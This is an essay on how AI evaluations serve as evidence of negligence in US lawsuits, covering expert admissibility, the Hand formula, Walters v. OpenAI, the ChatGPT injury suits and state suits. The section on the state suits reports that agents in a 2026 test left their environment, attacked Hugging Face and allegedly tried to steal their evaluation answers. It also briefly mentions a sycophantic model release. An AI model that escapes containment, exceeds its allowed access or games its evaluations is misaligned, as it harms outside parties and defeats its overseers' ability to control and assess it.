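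Kaye and Stern address the developer's argument more directly, writing that when a study with low power finds no significant effect, its results may be "more fairly described as inconclusive rather than negative." A study that had a good chance of detecting an effect and found none can be persuasive evidence that the effect is small or absent. The trial's result on the core tasks is clearly inconclusive about a doubling.

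Under the same chapter, a very large p-value can make a result inadmissible as proof of an effect, which limits how the plaintiffs can use the trial. The p-value for the core tasks was 0.759, meaning that if AI made no difference, a result at least this favorable to AI would occur about 76% of the time. The judge should stop either expert from misstating this as a 76% chance that AI makes no difference.

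### The developer's trial under Rule 702

The plaintiffs object under part (a) that the trial tested other models. The developer replies that the attacker was a novice, like the participants, and that jurors may not realize how hard laboratory work is even with good instructions. The judge would probably find the trial helpful on that point, but whether its results apply to this model is a separate question.

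On part (b), the plaintiffs will emphasize that only nine people succeeded. That is enough data to calculate the interval from 0.24 to 2.62 but not to support an opinion that AI has no effect. The judge could therefore admit the numbers and exclude the opinion.

The method easily satisfies part (c). Hong and colleagues registered their plan before the trial began, assigned participants at random, kept the assessors from knowing who had used AI, and published their code. They did replace the statistical test in their original plan with one better suited to small numbers, and after the trial ended they lowered the passing mark for one task. They made both changes before they knew which participants were in which group, so they could not have chosen the changes to favor a particular result.

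The plaintiffs may also attack the funding, some of which came from the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' association. The funders had no authority over the design, although the Forum and another funder each had a seat on the advisory board that authorized publication. A judge would normally leave this objection to cross-examination.

The developer's preferred opinion would fail under part (d). The trial measured how ordinary novices performed after four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of those with AI never uploaded an image to the models. A determined attacker might get more out of a model, which is the familiar problem of elicitation. Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst-case risk. An expert who used the trial to rule out serious help would go further than the researchers did.

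The plaintiffs' expert could also overstate the evidence. Among participants who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, 79.7% of those with AI succeeded at cell culture, compared with 62.5% of those without it, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.025). But the researchers made several comparisons without adjusting for the number of tests, and excluding people who dropped out can make randomly assigned groups less comparable. The expert could report this finding alongside the other results, though presenting it alone as proof that AI helps would be misleading.

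### Whether a 2025 result applies to a 2026 model

The uplift trial ended on August 22, 2025, about seven months before the hypothetical release. Participants had the newest models only near the end, with about two weeks of access to GPT-5 and a few days of access to Claude Opus 4.1. Under *Joiner*, the developer would need evidence connecting those models to the one in the lawsuit.

The developer could argue that the main obstacle was manual skill, which a better chatbot would not supply. The trial offers some support for this. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, and people who used AI more did not do significantly better at cell culture. But the models also made factual mistakes, particularly on a task that required analyzing DNA sequences. A newer model might avoid those mistakes, so the developer cannot assume the obstacles stayed the same.

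Later tests show why an expert cannot simply extend a trend. In its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic described a trial in which biologists with doctorates wrote a procedure for producing a difficult virus. Graders checked each procedure for 18 possible critical failures. Procedures written with Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 failures, compared with 6.6 for the newer Opus 4.6 and 4.3 for Mythos Preview. The groups had only 10 to 12 people each, and the Opus 4.5 group had four days instead of three, so the apparent decline from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 may not be real. Nobody produced a complete procedure. Still, the improvement with Mythos Preview is a good reason not to treat a mid-2025 result as an upper limit.

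An old positive result is usually more informative about a new model than an old null result. If a 2025 model had clearly helped novices, a developer would struggle to argue that its more capable successor did not, but a null result in 2025 leaves open whether a later model helps them. I therefore expect a judge to exclude an opinion that this trial shows the 2026 model is safe, unless the developer has compared the older and newer models on the same tasks and found little difference.

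Demanding a laboratory trial of every new model would be unreasonable, though. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory (2025)*, which reports a pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory, notes that such studies can take months to plan and run, and the developer may have replaced the model by then. Comparing the old and new models on written tasks would be a quick, practical way to judge whether the older trial was still relevant.

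The trial could also be relevant to what the developer knew. Hong and colleagues published it in February 2026, a month before the hypothetical release. If the managers read it and relied on it, jurors could consider that when deciding whether the release was reasonable under the applicable standard of care. The plaintiffs could then point to the paper's warnings about low statistical power and newer models.

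### How the experts would have to word their opinions

A judge would probably let both experts testify within limits. The first row assumes the developer's records show that assignment was random, grading was blind, and "± 13%" was a standard deviation.

| Opinion offered | Probable ruling | Wording that could survive |
|---|---|---|
| Plaintiffs: "The model makes a biological attack 2.5 times as likely." | Excluded | "People who used the model scored 38 points higher on written plans, with a 95% interval of 25 to 51 points. The groups were small, and every participant made critical errors." |
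| Plaintiffs: "The developer knew the model was dangerous." | Excluded, because an expert cannot testify to what the managers were thinking | "The study gave the developer evidence that the model could improve a novice's plan. It was too small to measure the improvement precisely." |
| Plaintiffs: "The randomized trial proves that AI helps novices in the laboratory." | Excluded | "More people with AI succeeded on most individual tasks, but none of those differences was significant when the researchers included everyone." |
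| Developer: "AI does not help novices do this work." | Excluded | "With mid-2025 models, 5.2% of novices completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% without AI. The trial was too small to rule out a doubling." |
| Developer: "The trial shows that our 2026 model was safe." | Excluded without evidence comparing the models | "The trial shows that this work was difficult for novices using mid-2025 models. It did not test the model in this case." |

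Neither expert could tell the jury whether the model helped this particular man, which would depend on his conversations with it.

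## Proving that testing was adequate or negligent

Even if both experts in the biological weapons case kept to that wording, the jury would still have to decide whether the developer had been careless. Jurors would ask whether a reasonable developer would have tested more before release or responded differently to the results it had.

### Enough evidence for a jury

Evidence can be admissible under Rule 702 and still be too weak to win. On a motion for summary judgment, the judge considers all the admissible evidence and decides whether a reasonable jury could find that the plaintiff proved every element of the claim.

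In *Brooke Group v. Brown & Williamson Tobacco* (1993), an economist testified that a cigarette maker's price cuts threatened competition, and the jury found for the rival that had sued. The Supreme Court held that the economist's opinion could not support the verdict because established facts about the market contradicted that opinion.

A genuine transcript of a model explaining how to make a weapon would be easy to admit, but it would not show that a careful developer would have found the problem and prevented it. A plaintiff with no other evidence would probably lose on the issue of breach without a trial.

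### The Hand formula

The best-known test of reasonable care comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A barge broke loose in New York Harbor and sank while its attendant was ashore. Judge Learned Hand of the Second Circuit reasoned that the owner's duty to keep someone aboard depended on the probability of an accident (P), the size of the resulting loss (L) and the burden of the precaution (B). Omitting the precaution is negligent if:

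B < P × L

The cost of an AI test should be compared with the harm the test would prevent, which is less than all the harm the model might cause. Suppose testing a chatbot in long conversations with simulated users would cost its developer $8 million, including the cost of delaying the release. There is a 20% chance that the chatbot has a fault that would cause $100 million of harm. The test would find the fault 60% of the time, and the developer could then fix it cheaply. The test would therefore prevent 0.2 × 0.6 × $100 million, or $12 million, of expected harm, so skipping it would be negligent. If the test found the fault only 30% of the time, it would prevent $6 million of expected harm, and skipping it would be reasonable.

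An evaluation's error rate matters to breach as well as to admissibility. A plaintiff who complains about an omitted test has to show that it would have been fairly good at finding the fault, so the plaintiff cannot also argue that all such tests are worthless. A developer that relies on similar tests to show that it took care will have difficulty arguing that the omitted test had little value.

Nobody can measure these quantities precisely, and judges do not normally give jurors the formula. California judges tell them to consider what a reasonably careful person would have done in the same situation. The formula still helps lawyers decide which facts to prove. For instance, a very small risk to each user can justify an expensive test if the product has enough users. A fault that kills one in 10 million users would kill 50 people if the product had 500 million users.

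### What other developers do

A developer will often defend its testing by showing that its competitors tested no more than it did. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Hand explained why this is not a complete defense. Two tugs lost their coal barges in a gale off the New Jersey coast. Neither tug had a working radio, so the crews missed forecasts that would have kept them in harbor. Only one tug line supplied its boats with radios, but Hand held the tugs' owner liable because "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting a useful device.

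Courts generally treat industry custom as evidence of reasonable care but not as conclusive proof. A plaintiff could use *The T.J. Hooper* to argue that developers should have tested long conversations even if none did. The analogy would be weak if nobody had devised a workable test when the developer released its model, because the radios in that case were cheap and already on sale.

A plaintiff usually needs an expert to establish the standard of care when it is outside jurors' common knowledge. In *Miller v. Los Angeles County Flood Control District* (1973), California's supreme court ruled against plaintiffs who sued a home's builder after a flood but offered no expert on how careful builders work. Jurors are no more likely to know how many attempts or how large a token budget a careful evaluator would use. But jurors may not need an expert to see that a company was careless if it ignored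 a clear warning.

The expert has to describe what reasonable developers do, which may differ from what the expert would have done. An academic who testified only that they would have tested for another month would be stating a personal preference. System cards, government guidance and testimony from people who have worked at several developers could all help show what reasonable developers do.

### Failure to test as part of another claim

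In many states, a plaintiff cannot win simply by proving that a manufacturer failed to test its product, because courts treat testing as part of the duties to design the product safely and to warn about its dangers. In *Kociemba v. G.D. Searle* (1989), a case about a contraceptive device, a federal court in Minnesota reasoned that poor testing injures nobody unless it leads the company to sell a product with a defect or an inadequate warning.

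California's Court of Appeal took a similar view in *Valentine v. Baxter Healthcare* (1999), which concerned breast implants. It refused to recognize an independent duty to conduct long-term tests when the link between the lack of testing and the plaintiff's injury depended on what the tests would have shown, which was unknown. The court wrote that such liability would be "beyond the pale" of California tort law.

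A developer's failure to run tests can still help prove a design or warning claim. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), an asbestos case under Texas law, the Fifth Circuit held manufacturers to the knowledge of an expert in their field, including what reasonable tests would have revealed. A developer therefore cannot defend itself by saying it did not know of a risk if a careful company would have known.

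To win a claim based on an omitted test, the plaintiff must prove that a reasonable developer would have run the test, that it would have revealed the problem, that the developer would then have changed the product or warned users, and that this would have prevented the injury. An expert can often determine whether the test would have revealed the problem by running it on a preserved copy of the model, using methods available before release. Proving that the change or warning would have prevented the injury is usually harder, because it depends on what a particular person would have done.

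### Walters v. OpenAI

A Georgia court rejected a negligence argument against an AI developer because the plaintiff offered no evidence of the standard of care. A journalist, Fred Riehl, asked ChatGPT to summarize a lawsuit involving a gun-rights group. ChatGPT wrongly answered that the suit accused radio host Mark Walters of embezzling the group's money. Riehl realized the error within 90 minutes, but Walters sued OpenAI for defamation.

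Judge Tracie Cason granted OpenAI summary judgment in Walters's defamation suit in May 2025. Law professor Goldman's *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* quotes her finding that Walters had no evidence of what procedures a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have used, or that OpenAI had fallen short of them. OpenAI's expert testified that its efforts to reduce errors were "industry-leading", and Walters did not try to rebut him. According to the ABA Journal, the judge also relied on OpenAI's "extensive steps" to warn users about mistakes.

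Walters argued that releasing ChatGPT was negligent because OpenAI knew it would make things up. In a brief to the Gwinnett County Superior Court (2025), his lawyers cited OpenAI's expert report as evidence of that knowledge. Judge Cason replied that this rule would make a developer liable for every mistaken answer, no matter how careful the developer had been. By the same reasoning, the failure rates in a system card would not be enough to prove negligence. The plaintiff would also need to show that a reasonable developer would have lowered the rates, delayed the release or given a better warning.

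The ruling would have limited influence in an injury case. It comes from a trial court, and Cason also ruled for OpenAI because Riehl had not believed the answer and Walters admitted suffering no damage. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025) explains that Walters was a public figure, so he would have had to prove actual malice, a more demanding standard than negligence. Defamation law also required comparing OpenAI with others of similar skill and experience, which gives custom more weight than in an ordinary negligence suit.

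The phrase "industry-leading" should have received more scrutiny. An expert in federal court should have to compare the developer's methods with those of its competitors. Under *The T.J. Hooper*, even the industry leader may have done too little. Goldman points out that OpenAI is large enough to effectively set the industry standard, so it will probably always meet it. A plaintiff's expert could respond by identifying a specific available test or safeguard that OpenAI did not use.

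### The ChatGPT injury suits

The suits over deaths and mental illness allegedly linked to ChatGPT will probably test these arguments more thoroughly. A judge coordinated the first twelve in February 2026, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The order in San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) covered suits from both Los Angeles and San Francisco. Coordination lets one judge manage the cases' shared questions before trial, while each family keeps its own claim. The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reported 33 suits before Judge Ethan Schulman by December 1.

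One of the plaintiffs is Kristie Carrier, whose daughter Alice, a 24-year-old web developer, killed herself in July 2025. In *Carrier v. OpenAI Foundation*, a Tech Justice Law case, she alleges that OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman overruled his safety team and released GPT-4o in May 2024 after compressing months of safety testing into one week. She quotes an employee saying the company planned the launch party "prior to knowing if it was safe to launch," though that remark could face a hearsay objection. She claims defective design, inadequate warnings, unfair business practices and wrongful death. She does not claim failure to test, which is sensible in California after *Valentine*.

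The allegation about the single week is only weakly connected to Alice's death, although it sounds damaging. *The Washington Post* reported in July 2024 that the hurried tests concerned catastrophic harms, such as help with biological weapons and hacking. Spending longer on those tests would probably not have revealed how GPT-4o would treat a suicidal user over several months. OpenAI told the newspaper that it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

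Carrier also alleges that ChatGPT kept replying appropriately to Alice throughout 2024, including the months after GPT-4o became the default model, and that updates then changed its behavior. Her lawyers may therefore do better to focus on how OpenAI tested the updates. In May 2025 the company explained why it had released and then withdrawn an overly agreeable version of GPT-4o the month before. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but the formal evaluations and user trials looked good, and none of the evaluations used to approve releases specifically measured excessive agreement. Alice died two months after this explanation. Her mother could argue that OpenAI knew about the gap in its testing by then, but she would still have to show that the version Alice used had the same fault.

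OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, not a product. If Schulman agrees, the families could lose their strict liability claims, which do not require them to prove carelessness. They could still sue for negligence, and OpenAI's testing would then matter even more. OpenAI disputes causation in *Raine*, and it has raised the question of duty in a federal suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports its argument that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn in a way that could have prevented the attack.

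No jury appears to have ruled on OpenAI's testing by early December 2026. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* noted early that year that the court in *Raine* had not yet decided duty, defect or causation, and KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* described the San Francisco litigation as continuing on December 1. A related federal case, where Rule 702 would govern any expert testimony, may produce a ruling on expert evidence first. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reported in April that Judge Richard Seeborg had refused to dismiss or pause that suit, which concerns a man who killed his mother and then himself.

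### The state suits

On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. They allege that ChatGPT reinforces delusions, gives dangerous medical advice and sometimes encourages users to harm themselves or others. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the states also accuse the company of rushing from one release to the next without enough safety testing.

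The states mainly claim that OpenAI misled consumers about safety. In a deception case, they would not normally have to prove what a reasonable developer would have tested. If OpenAI told parents that ChatGPT was safe while its own tests showed serious failures, the contradiction could support the states' claim even if the testing was excellent. OpenAI could respond by pointing to the warnings it gave and the context of each statement.

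OpenAI answered that it has "industry-leading" protections for different ages and that "no system can be perfect", according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). This defense closely resembles the one that succeeded in *Walters*, but it would help less against a claim that a particular safety statement was false.

The eight states suing OpenAI want penalties, damages and changes to ChatGPT. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that some also want courts to restrict self-improving models unless their alignment with human values can be demonstrated. Such an order would require the developer to prove safety, which current evaluations could hardly do. The eight suits were less than two months old in early December. Florida had sued in June, and two of its ten claims allege negligence, according to The Next Web's *Florida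 becomes the first state to sue OpenAI*.

Iowa has a separate count over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. It follows a July 2026 incident in which agents in an OpenAI test reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and other attorneys general wrote to OpenAI alleging that the agents were trying to steal the answers to their evaluation. Fox Business' *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records* reports the allegation that OpenAI failed to confirm that its test environment was isolated.

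California's attorney general sued over the same attack in November, as Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reported. In *People of the State of California v. OpenAI Foundation*, the state claims unfair competition and public nuisance. It alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight, and that it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it.

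In these claims, the testing itself caused the alleged harm. The state complains that OpenAI removes safeguards from experimental models, but testing a model without safeguards is often the best way to find out what it can do. A careful developer therefore has to consider how to contain a model as well as how to elicit its capabilities. An expert on the standard of care might need to explain how to isolate a network and monitor agents, which many specialists in designing test questions could not do.

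### Knowledge, omissions and ignored results

A bad result helps plaintiffs most when the developer saw it before release and ignored it. In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* (1981), a boy suffered severe burns when a Ford Pinto caught fire after a rear-end collision. Ford's crash tests had shown that the fuel tank was vulnerable, and cheap fixes were available. The jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages, which the trial judge cut to $3.5 million, and a California appeals court upheld the reduced award.

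An AI developer would be in a similar position if its testers reported that a model regularly encouraged self-harm and managers released it unchanged. Its defense would be much stronger if the managers had investigated the report, retrained the model and tested it again, even if the second test missed something, so the jury needs to see the sequence of decisions as well as the scores.

Complaints about omitted tests depend more on expert testimony. GPT-4o scored lower on self-harm in long conversations than on single prompts, which could help show that a longer test would have revealed a problem. OpenAI could reply that the better test came later, and that juries should judge a developer by what it could reasonably have known at release.

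A developer's best evidence of care is often its procedure. The developer could show that it set its thresholds before testing, gave outside evaluators enough time, and changed or delayed releases after bad results. If it had never changed a release because of a test, that would suggest that the tests had little influence.

The developer may also argue that nobody knew how to measure the danger reliably. This can be a good answer to the claim that it should have run a particular test, but it does not show that releasing the model was reasonable, because an unknown probability of harm does not count as zero under the Hand formula. If nobody could tell how dangerous the model was, a careful company might have released it to a small group first or watched for problems more closely.

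### Who loses when the methods are weak

In a negligence case, weak evaluation methods generally hurt the plaintiff more than the defendant, because the plaintiff must prove breach, starts with less information and usually has less money for new tests.

Plaintiffs are at less of a disadvantage when they have transcripts and internal messages. A mother who can show jurors what the chatbot told her daughter does not need an evaluation to prove that it gave those answers. The developer may have to defend an expert opinion about the model's general safety, which is difficult to do, in order to rebut evidence that jurors can read for themselves. A plaintiff in a case about biological weapons would depend much more on experts, because jurors could not judge whether the model's advice was useful.

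California law can also shift the burden of proof to the manufacturer in a strict liability claim. Under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), once the plaintiff proves that a product's design caused the injury, the manufacturer has to prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks. If ChatGPT counts as a product, weak evaluations could make it harder for OpenAI to prove this. Careful testing would not itself be a defense, although *Kim v. Toyota* (2018) allows evidence of industry custom when it bears on the balance of risks and benefits. The shifted burden gives OpenAI a practical reason to argue that ChatGPT is a service.

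### Statutes as a standard

New statutes could make the standard of care easier to prove. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a new model, they must also publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and disclose how far outside evaluators were involved. The attorney general enforces these duties, but an injured person might be able to use a violation as evidence.

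Under California's Evidence Code, jurors may presume negligence if a defendant broke a law, the violation caused the injury, the law aimed to prevent that kind of injury, and the plaintiff belonged to the group it protected. SB 53 concerns catastrophic risks, such as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, so it would be a poor basis for presuming negligence in a case about one suicide. The plaintiffs in the biological weapons case would have a better argument, although only a few people fell ill.

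Because SB 53 mostly lets each developer write its own framework, courts could use it to hold different companies to different standards. A developer that promised an uplift study and skipped it would be easier to sue than one that promised nothing. Complying with a statute does not normally prove that a company was careful, so a plaintiff could still argue that the promises were too weak. California's SB 243 is more relevant to the suicide cases because it requires operators of companion chatbots to have procedures for users who express suicidal thoughts and lets injured users sue. The parties could dispute whether ChatGPT is a companion chatbot.

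New York's RAISE Act imposes duties similar to those in SB 53 and is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. In Congress, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would require federal testing of the most advanced models, which could produce independent results for use in court. The AI LEAD Act would treat AI systems as products, settling the dispute over whether they are products or services. Both bills were introduced in September 2025 and will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes them first. Until a bill passes, a plaintiff can cite it only as a proposal.

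### Whether liability discourages testing

Developers can argue that liability will make them test less, because a company that never looks for a fault has no failed tests for a plaintiff to show the jury. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell developed a version of this argument in *Mandatory versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (2012). In their economic model, companies under a negligence rule learn more about risks when they can withhold bad results.

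Kip Viscusi's *Corporate Risk Analysis: A Reckless Act?* (2000) reports experiments in which several hundred potential jurors decided hypothetical cases about dangerous products. They tended to punish a company more severely if it had weighed the costs and benefits of a safety improvement before rejecting it. A developer might conclude that it should not put such an analysis in writing.

The strength of the incentive depends on how courts treat ignorance. In the earlier Hand example, the test costs $8 million and finds 60% of faults. The table below gives the developer's expected costs in millions of dollars, assuming that the developer fixes every fault it finds and that a careful test protects it from a negligence claim over any fault the test misses.

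| Rule | Cost if it skips the test | Cost if it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | 20 | 16 |
| Negligence, when plaintiffs can always prove that it should have tested | 20 | 8 |
| Negligence, when plaintiffs can prove this 30% of the time | 6 | 8 |

The last row is the only one in which the developer saves money by not testing. In this example, testing is cheaper if plaintiffs can prove the omission more than 40% of the time. Shavell reached a similar general conclusion in *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (1992). Strict liability gives companies a good reason to investigate, and negligence can too if courts consider what a company should have learned.

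Wendy Wagner argued in *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products* (1997) that chemical companies could benefit from not testing, because victims then lacked the evidence to prove causation. She proposed making it easier to sue companies that had neglected basic safety research. This would make it more expensive for companies not to test, whereas hiding test results from plaintiffs would leave victims with even less evidence.

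In *A Dose of Reality for Medical Malpractice Reform* (2013), Joanna Schwartz surveyed and interviewed hospital staff responsible for risk and safety. She found that hospitals had become more open about errors despite the threat of malpractice suits, and that they learned about some problems from the suits themselves. AI developers may behave differently, but her findings are a good reason to doubt that the risk of lawsuits inevitably stops companies from looking for faults.

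Testing can also help developers win cases. The think tank AEI argued that *Walters* encourages other developers to reduce falsehoods, because OpenAI's efforts to do so helped it defeat the negligence claim. Companies that plan to act on their test results have less reason to fear the Pinto case than those that plan to ignore them.

It is also difficult for a developer to stay ignorant of ordinary faults when outsiders can test its product. Researchers can talk to a public chatbot for months and publish what they find. The incentive argument is more convincing for dangerous capability evaluations, because these often need a version of the model without safeguards, which only the developer can provide.

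If lawmakers want to protect candor in that area, they could copy part of the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005. The act lets hospitals send analyses of errors to specialized safety organizations without making those analyses available to plaintiffs, but the patient's original records remain open to discovery. A similar rule for AI could protect a developer's frank discussions with a safety body while leaving the transcripts, scores and release decisions available to injured plaintiffs.
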